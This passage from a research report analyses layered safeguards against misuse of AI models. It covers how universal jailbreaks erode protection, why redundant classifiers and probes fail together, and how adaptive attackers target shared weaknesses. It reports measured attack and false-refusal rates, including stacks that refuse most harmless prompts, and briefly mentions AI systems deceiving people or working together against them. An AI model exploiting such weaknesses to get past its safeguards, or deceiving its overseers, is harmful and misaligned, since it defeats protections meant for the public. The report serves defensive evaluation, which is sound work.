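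The delay approach can still be useful despite these results. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The safety case relies on much the same reasoning. But the equations require the full curve, measured for novices against all the safeguards, and the published figures don't include it.

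### When a new jailbreak appears

Even a good estimate of the effort needed to evade safeguards goes out of date. After release, far more people can look for weaknesses than the developer could hire, and some will share what they find. An attacker can then download a jailbreak instead of working to discover one.

The safety case examines this with a simulation. Attempts start at random times, and the safeguards fail completely on a chosen date, as if someone had published a universal jailbreak. From that date, every attacker progresses at the pre-mitigation rate. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk climbs quickly and levels off at a higher value. With the example parameters, it crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

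The lag exists because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. In the invented example, someone on day 50 of a 300-day attempt hasn't got past the safeguards. A jailbreak published that day leaves them 250 days for the project and raises their chance of success from 2% to between 2% and 4%. Someone who starts the next day has the full 4% chance, but their attempt still takes 300 days. Someone on day 200 gains nothing, because they have already spent all the time needed to get past the safeguards.

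The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of discovering it, by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access. The simulated risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so one month is fast enough if the developer learns of the jailbreak within the first two. A jailbreak that circulates privately for ten weeks would leave too little time. The safety case therefore calls for continuous testing after release, with testers who search the internet for jailbreaks and have money to buy them.

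The three-month figure comes from the chosen parameters, and the safety case describes the one-month limit as arbitrary, so neither is a general result. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If it did, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

### How well the assumptions hold

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. According to the safety case, some are false, but a developer can make each of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. However, a developer that is too cautious everywhere will restrict useful models for no benefit, and it is not always clear which choice is the cautious one.

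One assumption is that attempts are independent. Ten attempts with a 2% chance each give 0.2 expected successes a year whether or not they are independent, but independence affects how the successes are spread over time. If the attempts are independent, about 18% of years have at least one success and very few have several. If all ten succeed or fail together, 98% of years have none and 2% have ten. Both situations count the same under a threshold for expected harm, although a health service that could cope with one outbreak might not cope with ten.

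The average itself is too low if the experts who chose the 2% assumed each attacker would work alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a shared jailbreak removes the delay for every attacker for the whole year. Expected successes are then 0.2 in a year without such a jailbreak and 0.5 in a year with one. The average is 0.23, which raises the uplift from 0.1 to 0.13. More frequent or longer failures would raise it further, so the estimate should include the chance of a shared failure from the start.

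The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is more worrying, because more people may try when success is more likely. If the protected assistant increased the number of attempts from 20 to 30, divided between the two groups as before, expected successes would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The number without AI would still be 0.1, so a 50% increase in attempts would double the uplift. Safeguards might also deter some people from trying, in which case the model would underestimate their benefit. Experts can choose a high value of a to be safe, but using that value both with and without the assistant still leaves out the additional attempts that the assistant causes.

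The model also assumes that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, so it uses the same D with and without the assistant. If AI help made successful attacks deadlier, the calculation would leave out that added harm. It would also leave out any benefit from safeguards that let an answer through but make it less useful.

The model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that realistic attackers may adapt their requests to the safeguards, and a test built on a fixed set of requests could then overstate the delay. The safety case partly allows for this by letting testers word requests as they like and choose the easiest ones.

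The model also assumes a fixed number of useful requests per day. This is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last experiment. But if attackers can collect answers in advance, a few days of open access might supply most of what they need, and closing the gap after a month would be too late.

Finally, the model assumes that a novice must spend at least two weeks before they have any chance of causing large-scale harm. That assumption suits a biological project with a long series of practical steps better than a cyberattack, where an AI agent can carry out many steps after a single instruction. GPT-5.5 has completed the 32-step attack on a simulated network, and the six-hour jailbreak also worked on multi-step agent tasks. When harm needs only a few requests, almost all of the delay comes from finding the first working jailbreak, and the developer may have no time to respond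 before the damage is done. The safety case leaves such fast-moving harms as an open problem.

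## Why do separate safeguards fail together?

A published jailbreak that removes the whole delay for every attacker is an extreme case of safeguards failing together. Milder cases have several causes. Some requests are hard for every safeguard, and some safeguards share a component. Attackers look for whatever all the safeguards miss, and the people who run one safeguard rely on the others. The cause matters because a third safeguard can help a lot in one case and hardly at all in another, even if the first two have the same miss rates and the same correlation in both.

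### Requests that are hard for every safeguard

Much of the theory comes from safety-critical software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make such software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running all the versions at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs can still fail together, and their argument also applies to safeguards.

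Let θ(x) be the chance that a safeguard built by a randomly chosen team misses request x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their safeguards miss that particular request is θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives

joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the joint failure rate given by the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between requests, and it can't be negative. Suppose two safeguards each miss 19% of the same half of requests and 1% of the other half, so each misses 10% overall. The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 1%, but the correct rate is the average of 19% squared and 1% squared, which is 1.81%. The variance is the extra 0.81 percentage points.

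The two safeguards fail independently on any given request, but they are dependent across requests because a miss by one is evidence that the request is hard. Before anyone tests a request, there is a 50% chance that it comes from the hard half. Once the first safeguard has missed it, that chance is 95%, and the second safeguard's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 18.1%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult, which is unlikely for harmful requests.

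The effect can be much larger when failures are concentrated in a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which all programs' failures fall within the same 1% of inputs. One program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates. Adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

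Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all teams find the same things difficult. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams that use different methods, A and B, and so have different patterns of difficulty:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Covariance can be negative. If safeguard A misses 19% of the first half of requests and 1% of the second, while B does the reverse, each still misses 10% overall. Their joint failure rate is 19% times 1%, or 0.19%, less than a fifth of the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

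This result is encouraging, but a developer can't assume it will hold. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify claiming negative correlation in a real application, and the only example of it they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment. An unusual safeguard may also miss far more attempts overall, and its different weaknesses may not make up for that.

A more practical use of the theory is to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend this for intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer systems for signs of an attack. For each type, two safeguards together can miss no more attacks than the better one misses alone. The separate rates therefore show that the two safeguards with opposite weaknesses have a joint failure rate of at most 1%, whereas their overall miss rates show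 only that it is at most 10%. Littlewood and Strigini also advise designers to make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

### Common causes

Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. If a developer trains its input and output classifiers on the same examples, both may miss any kind of request that the examples leave out. A classifier adapted from the same base model as the assistant may share its gaps in knowledge. If a firm buys all its filters from one supplier, one faulty update can disable them all, and someone with a stolen administrator password might switch off both the classifiers and the account monitoring. Even safeguards with no training data in common usually apply to the same AI model, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out.

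Reliability engineers often represent common causes with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. For two components that each fail with probability p,

joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each safeguard misses 10% of attempts and β is 10%, both safeguards miss 1% of attempts through the common cause and another 0.81% by chance. The total is 1.81%, the same as in the example where half the requests were hard. The correlation between the two safeguards is about 0.09 in both cases, so testing pairs of safeguards couldn't distinguish one case from the other. The results differ once the developer adds more safeguards of the same kind.

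| Number of safeguards, each missing 10% | Independent failures | Shared difficulty | Common cause, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.012% | 1.00% |

Each new safeguard still removes most of the remaining failures when the problem is shared difficulty, but a common cause keeps the joint failure rate at 1% or higher, however many safeguards the developer adds. In that case, the developer would do better to remove the common cause, for instance by giving the classifiers and the monitoring system separate administrators.

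The beta factor is the share of a safeguard's failures that have a common cause, so it changes when the other failures do. If the developer in the example cut each safeguard's separate failures from 9% to 1% and left the common cause alone, β would rise from 10% to 50%. A value taken from one system may therefore be badly wrong for another. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single number could describe how programs fail together, since the chance of a shared failure probably varies with the input.

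The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more.

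The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 tests with joint failures, a tenth as many.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. The programmers had not copied one another, and the shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and also that ordinary testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility matters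 for AI developers, who may improve several safeguards against the same test attacks. The failures that remain will tend to be ones those attacks don't cover, and all the safeguards may share them. Knight and Leveson reduced this problem by giving each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests.

The experiment used small programs, mostly inexperienced programmers and a single task, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. After supporters of the method strongly criticised the work, the pair published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy may still be useful despite the result. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups did worse than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to how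 reliable any particular group is.

### Attackers who look for the overlap

The calculations so far assume a fixed mix of requests, but an adaptive attacker chooses the mix. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies to deliberate attacks, though some security specialists conclude that it doesn't. Attackers may know what they intend to do, but they don't know everything about the system, and the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. Probability is the usual way to reason about such uncertainty, but it is a mistake to use probabilities calculated for the wrong mix of attacks.

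Each safeguard in the next table misses 10% of an ordinary mix of attempts. For each pair, the table shows how often both fail on that mix and how often both fail when an attacker sends only the kind of request the pair handles worst.

| How the two safeguards fail | Joint failure rate, ordinary mix | Joint failure rate, worst kind of request only |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | 0.19% | 0.19% |
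| Independently, all requests equally hard | 1% | 1% |
| Shared difficulty | 1.81% | 3.61% |
| Common cause, β = 10% | 1.81% | 100% |

The two safeguards give practically no protection against an attacker who has found the common cause of their failures. A developer who tested them on ordinary harmful requests would see both fail together less than 2% of the time and would have no sign of this weakness. If the safeguards had opposite weaknesses, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing which requests to send, because the requests that easily got past one safeguard would be likely to be stopped by the other.

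The right-hand column is the worst case, because a real attacker still has to find the weakness. If 1% of attempts would reveal it and the attacker tries at random, finding it takes 100 attempts on average. If the operator closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance of finding it with that account falls to about 18%. Attackers who need a particular answer are also limited in what they can try, since they can change the wording of a request but not its subject. The true risk is therefore between the two columns, depending on how much attackers can learn and how long they keep trying.

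Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the point with the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find websites. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If they all run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into all of them takes hardly more work than breaking into one, even though the number of safeguards is the same.

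Attackers also respond to a defender's spending. In 2008, methods for protecting US infrastructure against terrorism commonly multiplied threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula can lead defenders to spend on the wrong things, partly because the three quantities may be correlated. Attackers prefer weak targets, so reducing the vulnerability of one target can increase the threat to another.

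Suppose ten attackers a year target an AI service. Eight use its chat window, where they succeed 10% of the time, and two use its programming interface, where they succeed 5% of the time. The company can do only one of two things: cut the success rate in the chat window to 1%, or cut both rates to 3%. If no attackers switch, the first plan is better, with 0.18 expected successes a year compared with 0.3 for the second. But if everyone moves to the programming interface, the first plan leaves 0.5, while the second still leaves 0.3. The second plan is better if more than three of the eight attackers using the chat window would switch.

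Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model. The defender works out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against that response. This avoids the mistake in the example, but it can overstate how clever attackers are. Many people who misuse AI models probably don't know which entry point is weakest, and a company that plans only for those who do may spend too much defending against them. It would be sensible to calculate the risk both with and without switching, and to treat a plan as fragile if it looks good only without switching.

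### People who rely on each other's checks

In an organisation, adding a safeguard can weaken the others, because people who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully themselves.

Suppose one reviewer of suspicious accounts misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The company hires a second reviewer, and both relax until each misses 30%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, which is only slightly better than the original 10%. If each misses more than about 32%, the company was safer with one reviewer. At 35% each, for example, they miss about 12% together.

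*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Guards may put in less effort because they rely on each other, which Sagan calls "social shirking". People who feel better protected may also take more risks, which he calls overcompensation. An AI company might do this by releasing a more capable model, or by loosening a classifier to reduce false refusals, because it trusts the other layers. Finally, each extra guard could be an insider working for the attacker. If ten employees can switch off an AI company's classifiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of being such an insider, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them is.

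Knight and Leveson describe an example from software engineering. Supporters of multi-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would make up for it. Someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions by checking only that they agreed, which would hide the mistakes that both versions shared.

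Keeping teams apart doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can also block useful communication. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using separately written software versions on its 777 aircraft because doing so would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. The teams that build an AI company's safeguards likewise need to tell each other about new attacks, although sharing everything may leave them with the same assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to share information about attacks but have people outside those teams do the testing. Sagan gives no figure for how much people relax, and the effect may well be small in companies that measure each reviewer's performance separately.

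### Do AI safety techniques share failure conditions?

Dung and Mai, whose ten-protection example showed how much correlation matters, also tried to find out how far real AI safety techniques fail under the same conditions. In October 2025 they compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Their subject is alignment, getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, so some of the conditions, such as AI systems deceiving people or working together against them, have little to do with misuse.

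Dung and Mai found that the techniques that are cheapest to use share the most failure conditions. These include training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their count, the first is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two to the same five plus one more. All three start from similarly trained models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, is vulnerable to only two conditions. If it were combined with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, only dangerous generalisation from the model's training would clearly threaten both.

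Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to one that fails less often. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of attempts. If a second safeguard misses 5% of all attempts, but 40% of those the first one missed, both fail on 4% of attempts. If the second instead misses 20% of attempts, whether or not the first one caught them, both fail on 2%.

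The comparison is weaker evidence about how much real techniques overlap. Dung and Mai filled in the table by judgement and call their analysis exploratory. They count a technique as vulnerable to a condition if the condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. The study also leaves out monitoring and governance controls, which make up much of the protection against misuse. It is most relevant to refusal training, which uses some of the methods it covers, and provides little evidence about whether a classifier and a DNA-order check would fail together.

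After the online magazine Foom reported on the paper, a reader raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author accepted the criticism. The reader was thinking of powerful AI systems, but a human attacker can do the same, for instance by saving a jailbreak for a day when the monitoring team is short-staffed.

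The objection is right that a low measured correlation can't support a claim of low risk, because two safeguards that rarely fail together on ordinary requests may fail together every time against someone who has found the common cause of their failures. However, an attacker can't arrange a joint failure at will. An attempt that gets past every safeguard has to exist, and the attacker has to find it before running out of time or accounts. Both conditions depend on how the safeguards' weaknesses overlap, which Dung and Mai set out to study.

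If safeguards often fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them all, a skilled attacker can do at least as well by sending the same ordinary requests. A developer can therefore reject a stack of safeguards if a study finds that their failures are highly correlated, but needs to test attacks on the complete stack to show that it is good enough.

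## What have tests of complete safeguard stacks found?

Tests of complete stacks show the value of one strong safeguard more clearly than the value of combining several. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported the most detailed comparison. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time, in selected pairs and all together, so they could compare a stack's actual performance with the performance predicted from its parts. The safeguards protected small models from 2023, and the reported percentages don't describe any current product.

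### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the open-weight Vicuna-7B as their main model because it gives harmful answers fairly readily, and nobody can study how safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. They repeated the study on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more often.

One of the seven safeguards is a guard classifier that checks both the request and the answer. Two are probes, small classifiers that monitor the protected model's internal activity, one early in processing and one about midway through. Two are filters that detect unusual text. The last two are a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse and a voting method that puts several altered copies of each request to the model and follows the majority of its responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filters and probes to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

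An automated attack then searched for a wording that would get each of 100 harmful requests answered, taking into account the safeguard being tested. It ran three times per request, making 300 attempts against each safeguard. With no safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard classifier cut this to 3% and the voting method to 65%. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

### Do the safeguards fail together?

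Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this in three ways. They compared which harmful behaviours got past each safeguard, gave every safeguard the same prompts, and attacked the assembled stack.

For the behaviours, they attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 got through. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard classifier, two safeguards' failures appeared to overlap about as much as the results of two attacks on the model with no safeguards. The correlations for these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Three runs of the attack on the undefended model had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620, ranging from 0.564 to 0.658 depending on which two runs they compared. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is within the variation between undefended runs and so isn't evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

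Most of this correlation comes from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, although here it seems to lie mainly in the model and the choice of behaviours. The safeguards are still not independent, but the study can't show that they fail together because of anything they have in common.

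Every safeguard in a deployed stack receives the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their attacks and gave all of them to each safeguard. The early probe and one of the text filters blocked none of them, so both passed on whatever the model answered. This gave them a correlation of exactly 1, although a correlation of 1 would normally mean that two safeguards share every weakness. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the model's answer for nearly all the prompts, while the guard classifier blocked 786. A correlation between safeguards is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also run the same prompts with no safeguards.

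The Llama 2 results could mislead in the opposite way, because a high block rate doesn't show that a safeguard reduces risk. The midway probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), but nearly all of them would have failed anyway. The pattern of successful attacks was therefore almost the same with the probe as without it (a correlation of 0.965).

### The assembled stack and its cost

The table shows the results of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on the assembled stack around Vicuna, with and without the guard classifier. The predictions come from testing each safeguard separately. Predicted attack success is the share of behaviours that got past every safeguard, and predicted false refusals are the harmless prompts that at least one safeguard refused.

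| Safeguards in place | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, measured | False refusals, predicted | False refusals, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | – | 8% |
| Guard classifier only | – | 3.0% | – | 26% |
| The six others | 47% | 57% | 56% | 82% |
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 60% | 83% |

The best of the six weaker safeguards let through 65% of attempts on its own, and combining all six lowered that by about 7 percentage points. The reduction predicted from separate tests was 17 points. The product rule, which multiplies the six separate success rates, would have been much less accurate. It gives about 14%, a quarter of the true figure, because each rate already reflects the model's own resistance, and multiplying the rates counts that resistance six times.

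Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the search may explain much of it. With no safeguards, a given attempt succeeds 74% of the time and two runs have a correlation of 0.62. By the two-safeguard formula, both runs would then succeed on the same behaviour about 67% of the time. An analyst who treated the runs as tests of two safeguards would therefore predict a 67% success rate for a stack with no safeguards, when the actual rate is 74%. The results for the two probes were almost the same. Separate tests predicted 67% for the pair, and the assembled pair let through 75%. Neither probe blocked any of the prompts tuned against it, so the two had little opportunity to interact.

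Separate tests overestimated the stack's protection in all five comparisons on Vicuna that had enough successful attacks to tell. They also did so on Llama 2, where the six weaker safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The best of the six let through 5.3% by itself. Similarly, none of the four pairs tested on Vicuna did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Some did very slightly worse, which is probably noise from separate searches.

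The false refusals are better evidence that safeguards interact, because measuring them required no search for attacks and the result was the same in all three repeats. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones. The full stack refused 83 of them, including 23 that no safeguard refused when tested separately. This can happen because some safeguards change what the model is asked or how it answers. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to test for excessive refusal.

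Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because most of their requests are nothing like these prompts. Still, adding six safeguards to the guard classifier raised false refusals from 26% to 83%, and it reduced successful attacks only from 9 to 7 out of 300, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of the weak layers may still be worth keeping because they stop cruder attacks. One text filter stopped none of the prompts in the main attack but all of those in an older kind of attack, and it left false refusals at 8%, the rate for the model by itself. Such a filter is useful as long as nobody counts it as protection against better attacks. By contrast, the standing instruction to refuse raised false refusals to 39% and did nothing against the main attack. Developers can find these differences by testing each layer separately, although the separate results don't give an estimate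 for the whole stack.

### A second kind of attack

The 3% success rate against the guard classifier depended on the kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests with another kind of automated attack, which evaluated about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. As expected with so much less searching, it succeeded less often against the undefended model, 22% of the time instead of 74%. But its success rate against the guard classifier was higher, at 19% instead of 3%.

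Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts failed. But 78% failed with no safeguards, so the guard seems to have added little protection against this attack. The comparison is rough, because attacks on a safeguard generally had the advantage of starting from prompts found against the undefended model. An attacker who used both methods would have got past the guard in 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%. That is seven times the figure for the first attack alone, and more relevant for a patient attacker.

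The second attack did confirm the result about pairs. Two runs against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards that excluded the guard had a correlation more than 0.030 above that. The same comparison failed on Llama 2, because attacks on the undefended model succeeded only about 15% of the time and the correlation between runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50. This seriously limits the method's use on commercial systems, because correlations can be measured well only for safeguards that fail fairly often, and the stacks that matter most for catastrophic misuse are supposed to fail very rarely.

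The study also tested only two models, both with 7 billion parameters, and two attacks, each limited to a single message and unable to switch between strategies. An AI grader decided which answers were harmful. A human annotator, one of the two authors, checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels raises measured attack success by up to 6 percentage points for some safeguards but doesn't change the conclusion about pairs.

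There is also evidence that a stack's measured strength depends on who attacks it. In *STACK* (2025), by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, conventional attacks on a stack of safeguards had a 0% success rate, while an attack designed to defeat the stack succeeded 71% of the time.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Production systems have much better safeguards than Vicuna did, and their developers have to keep false refusals low enough for paying customers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's approach, in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output as it appears. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution". The input classifier was also meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier. The original system refused an additional 0.38% of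 real traffic and required about 23% more computation.

Anthropic tested a series of replacements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, using paid testers who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that does this for all eight.

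| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

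Anthropic calls the last system production-grade, and testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. The rebuilt version of the older system used in this comparison had a false-refusal rate of only 0.073%, compared with the original 0.38%. The new system's improvement in false refusals is therefore smaller when measured against the rebuilt version. The clearest gain is in computation, which fell by more than 95%.

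The improvement in security is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and if they occurred at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of the system in the third row, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is no evidence of improvement. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the systems protected different models.

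A system may also have a universal jailbreak that testers did not find. Testers in the bounty programme found none for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme later found one, with what Cunningham and colleagues describe as substantial effort. The production-grade system may be stronger, but its published test could have missed a universal jailbreak in the same way.

Getting past the safeguards also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with another, both of kinds that had been a problem for the older system. AISI's uplift model leaves out this effect. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying on it, since the drop varies a lot between attacks and someone may find an attack that reduces performance less.

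### Strong layers or useful combination?

The biggest security gain came from replacing separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, which had about half the rate of high-risk jailbreaks. An output can look harmless unless it is read alongside the request, and combining two separate verdicts doesn't fully make up for that. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single system also used a larger model to check outputs and cost 50% more to run. Even so, the result supports using one classifier that reads the whole exchange over two that each read half. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because only two jailbreaks were found against the newer system.

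In the system with a small classifier followed by a larger one, a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it. This is because the small classifier can't refuse anything itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one, which makes the decision. For example, if the small classifier misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the larger one clears 5% of those it receives, the system misses about 6% in total, which is worse than either classifier's own rate. With defence in depth, each classifier could block exchanges on its own, and the total miss rate would be 0.05% if their misses were independent.

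Using a small classifier to screen traffic for a larger one reduces running costs and false refusals. The small classifier flagged about 10% of all traffic, so the service would be unusable if it refused everything it flagged. If the larger classifier then rejects one in 200 of the exchanges it receives, only 0.05% of all traffic is refused. This design is sensible, but multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates would badly underestimate the overall miss rate, because a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, any blocking safeguard could stop an exchange on its own, which led to more refusals.

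The production-grade system contains one useful combination. For suspicious exchanges, it adds the scores of a probe and an external classifier, with nearly equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues tested this combination on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let fewer attacks through than either the probe or the classifier alone, and it also beat a pair of external classifiers that took more compute to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Anthropic had trained all of them on the same kind of data, so the difference is probably because the probe, unlike the classifiers, uses the model's internal activity.

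Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on AI agents' actions, without an adaptive attacker. Two AI judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and one judge plus a layer of fixed rules was equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

These results support combining safeguards that work from different information, but they come from fixed sets of examples. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to score it, which slightly inflates the result. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the midway probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts an attack had tuned against it. Anthropic's probes may be better, and its testers did attack the finished system, but nobody has reported how much less resistant that system would be without the probe.

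Refusing 0.05% of traffic means refusing one request in 2,000. Most customers will never notice, but the refusals fall unevenly. If one request in 1,000 came from a legitimate biologist and all the refusals fell on that group, the system would refuse half of the biologists' requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The probe may therefore be the layer that researchers find most annoying, even though it adds the most new information.

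### The UK institute's record of attack times

The time AISI needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours after several companies added layers, including new refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and faster fixes for newly found jailbreaks. AISI credits these additions with the increase.

However, the two systems differed in other ways, and the 10-minute result relied on a weakness that was already public. Davies's comparison of 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful topics is better because both times come from the same model. The model's intelligence can't explain this thirtyfold difference. Companies have concentrated their classifiers and extra training on biology, and these defenses seem to be what slowed the attackers.

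In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability, as measured by a science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. More capable models can even be harder to protect if the program that monitors them doesn't improve too. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. That would also help explain why only two of four leading models held up in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

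The published times have not kept rising. The six hours for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026 were slightly less than the best result for biology in 2025. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

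Safeguards may still be improving despite this. Cyber requests may be harder to police than biological ones, because so much legitimate security work looks like an attack. The attackers are also improving. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated methods, and the institute now has an automated one. A system that takes a better-equipped team six hours to break may be better defended than one that took six hours a year earlier. Testers would have to try the same methods on old and new systems to separate the effects of better attacks and better safeguards on attack times.

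They also don't show whether the protection comes from one strong layer or from a useful combination. A model might take five hours to break because one classifier is excellent, because several mediocre safeguards have different weaknesses, or because the company repairs jailbreaks quickly. The most direct way to find out would be to have the same testers attack the system with each layer switched off in turn, but AISI's published results don't include such a test. So far, there is good evidence that companies can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but little evidence that they do it by combining independent layers. A developer who wants to cite the number of layers in its stack as evidence of safety would need to provide results from such a test.

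## How do training choices change what deployment safeguards must do?

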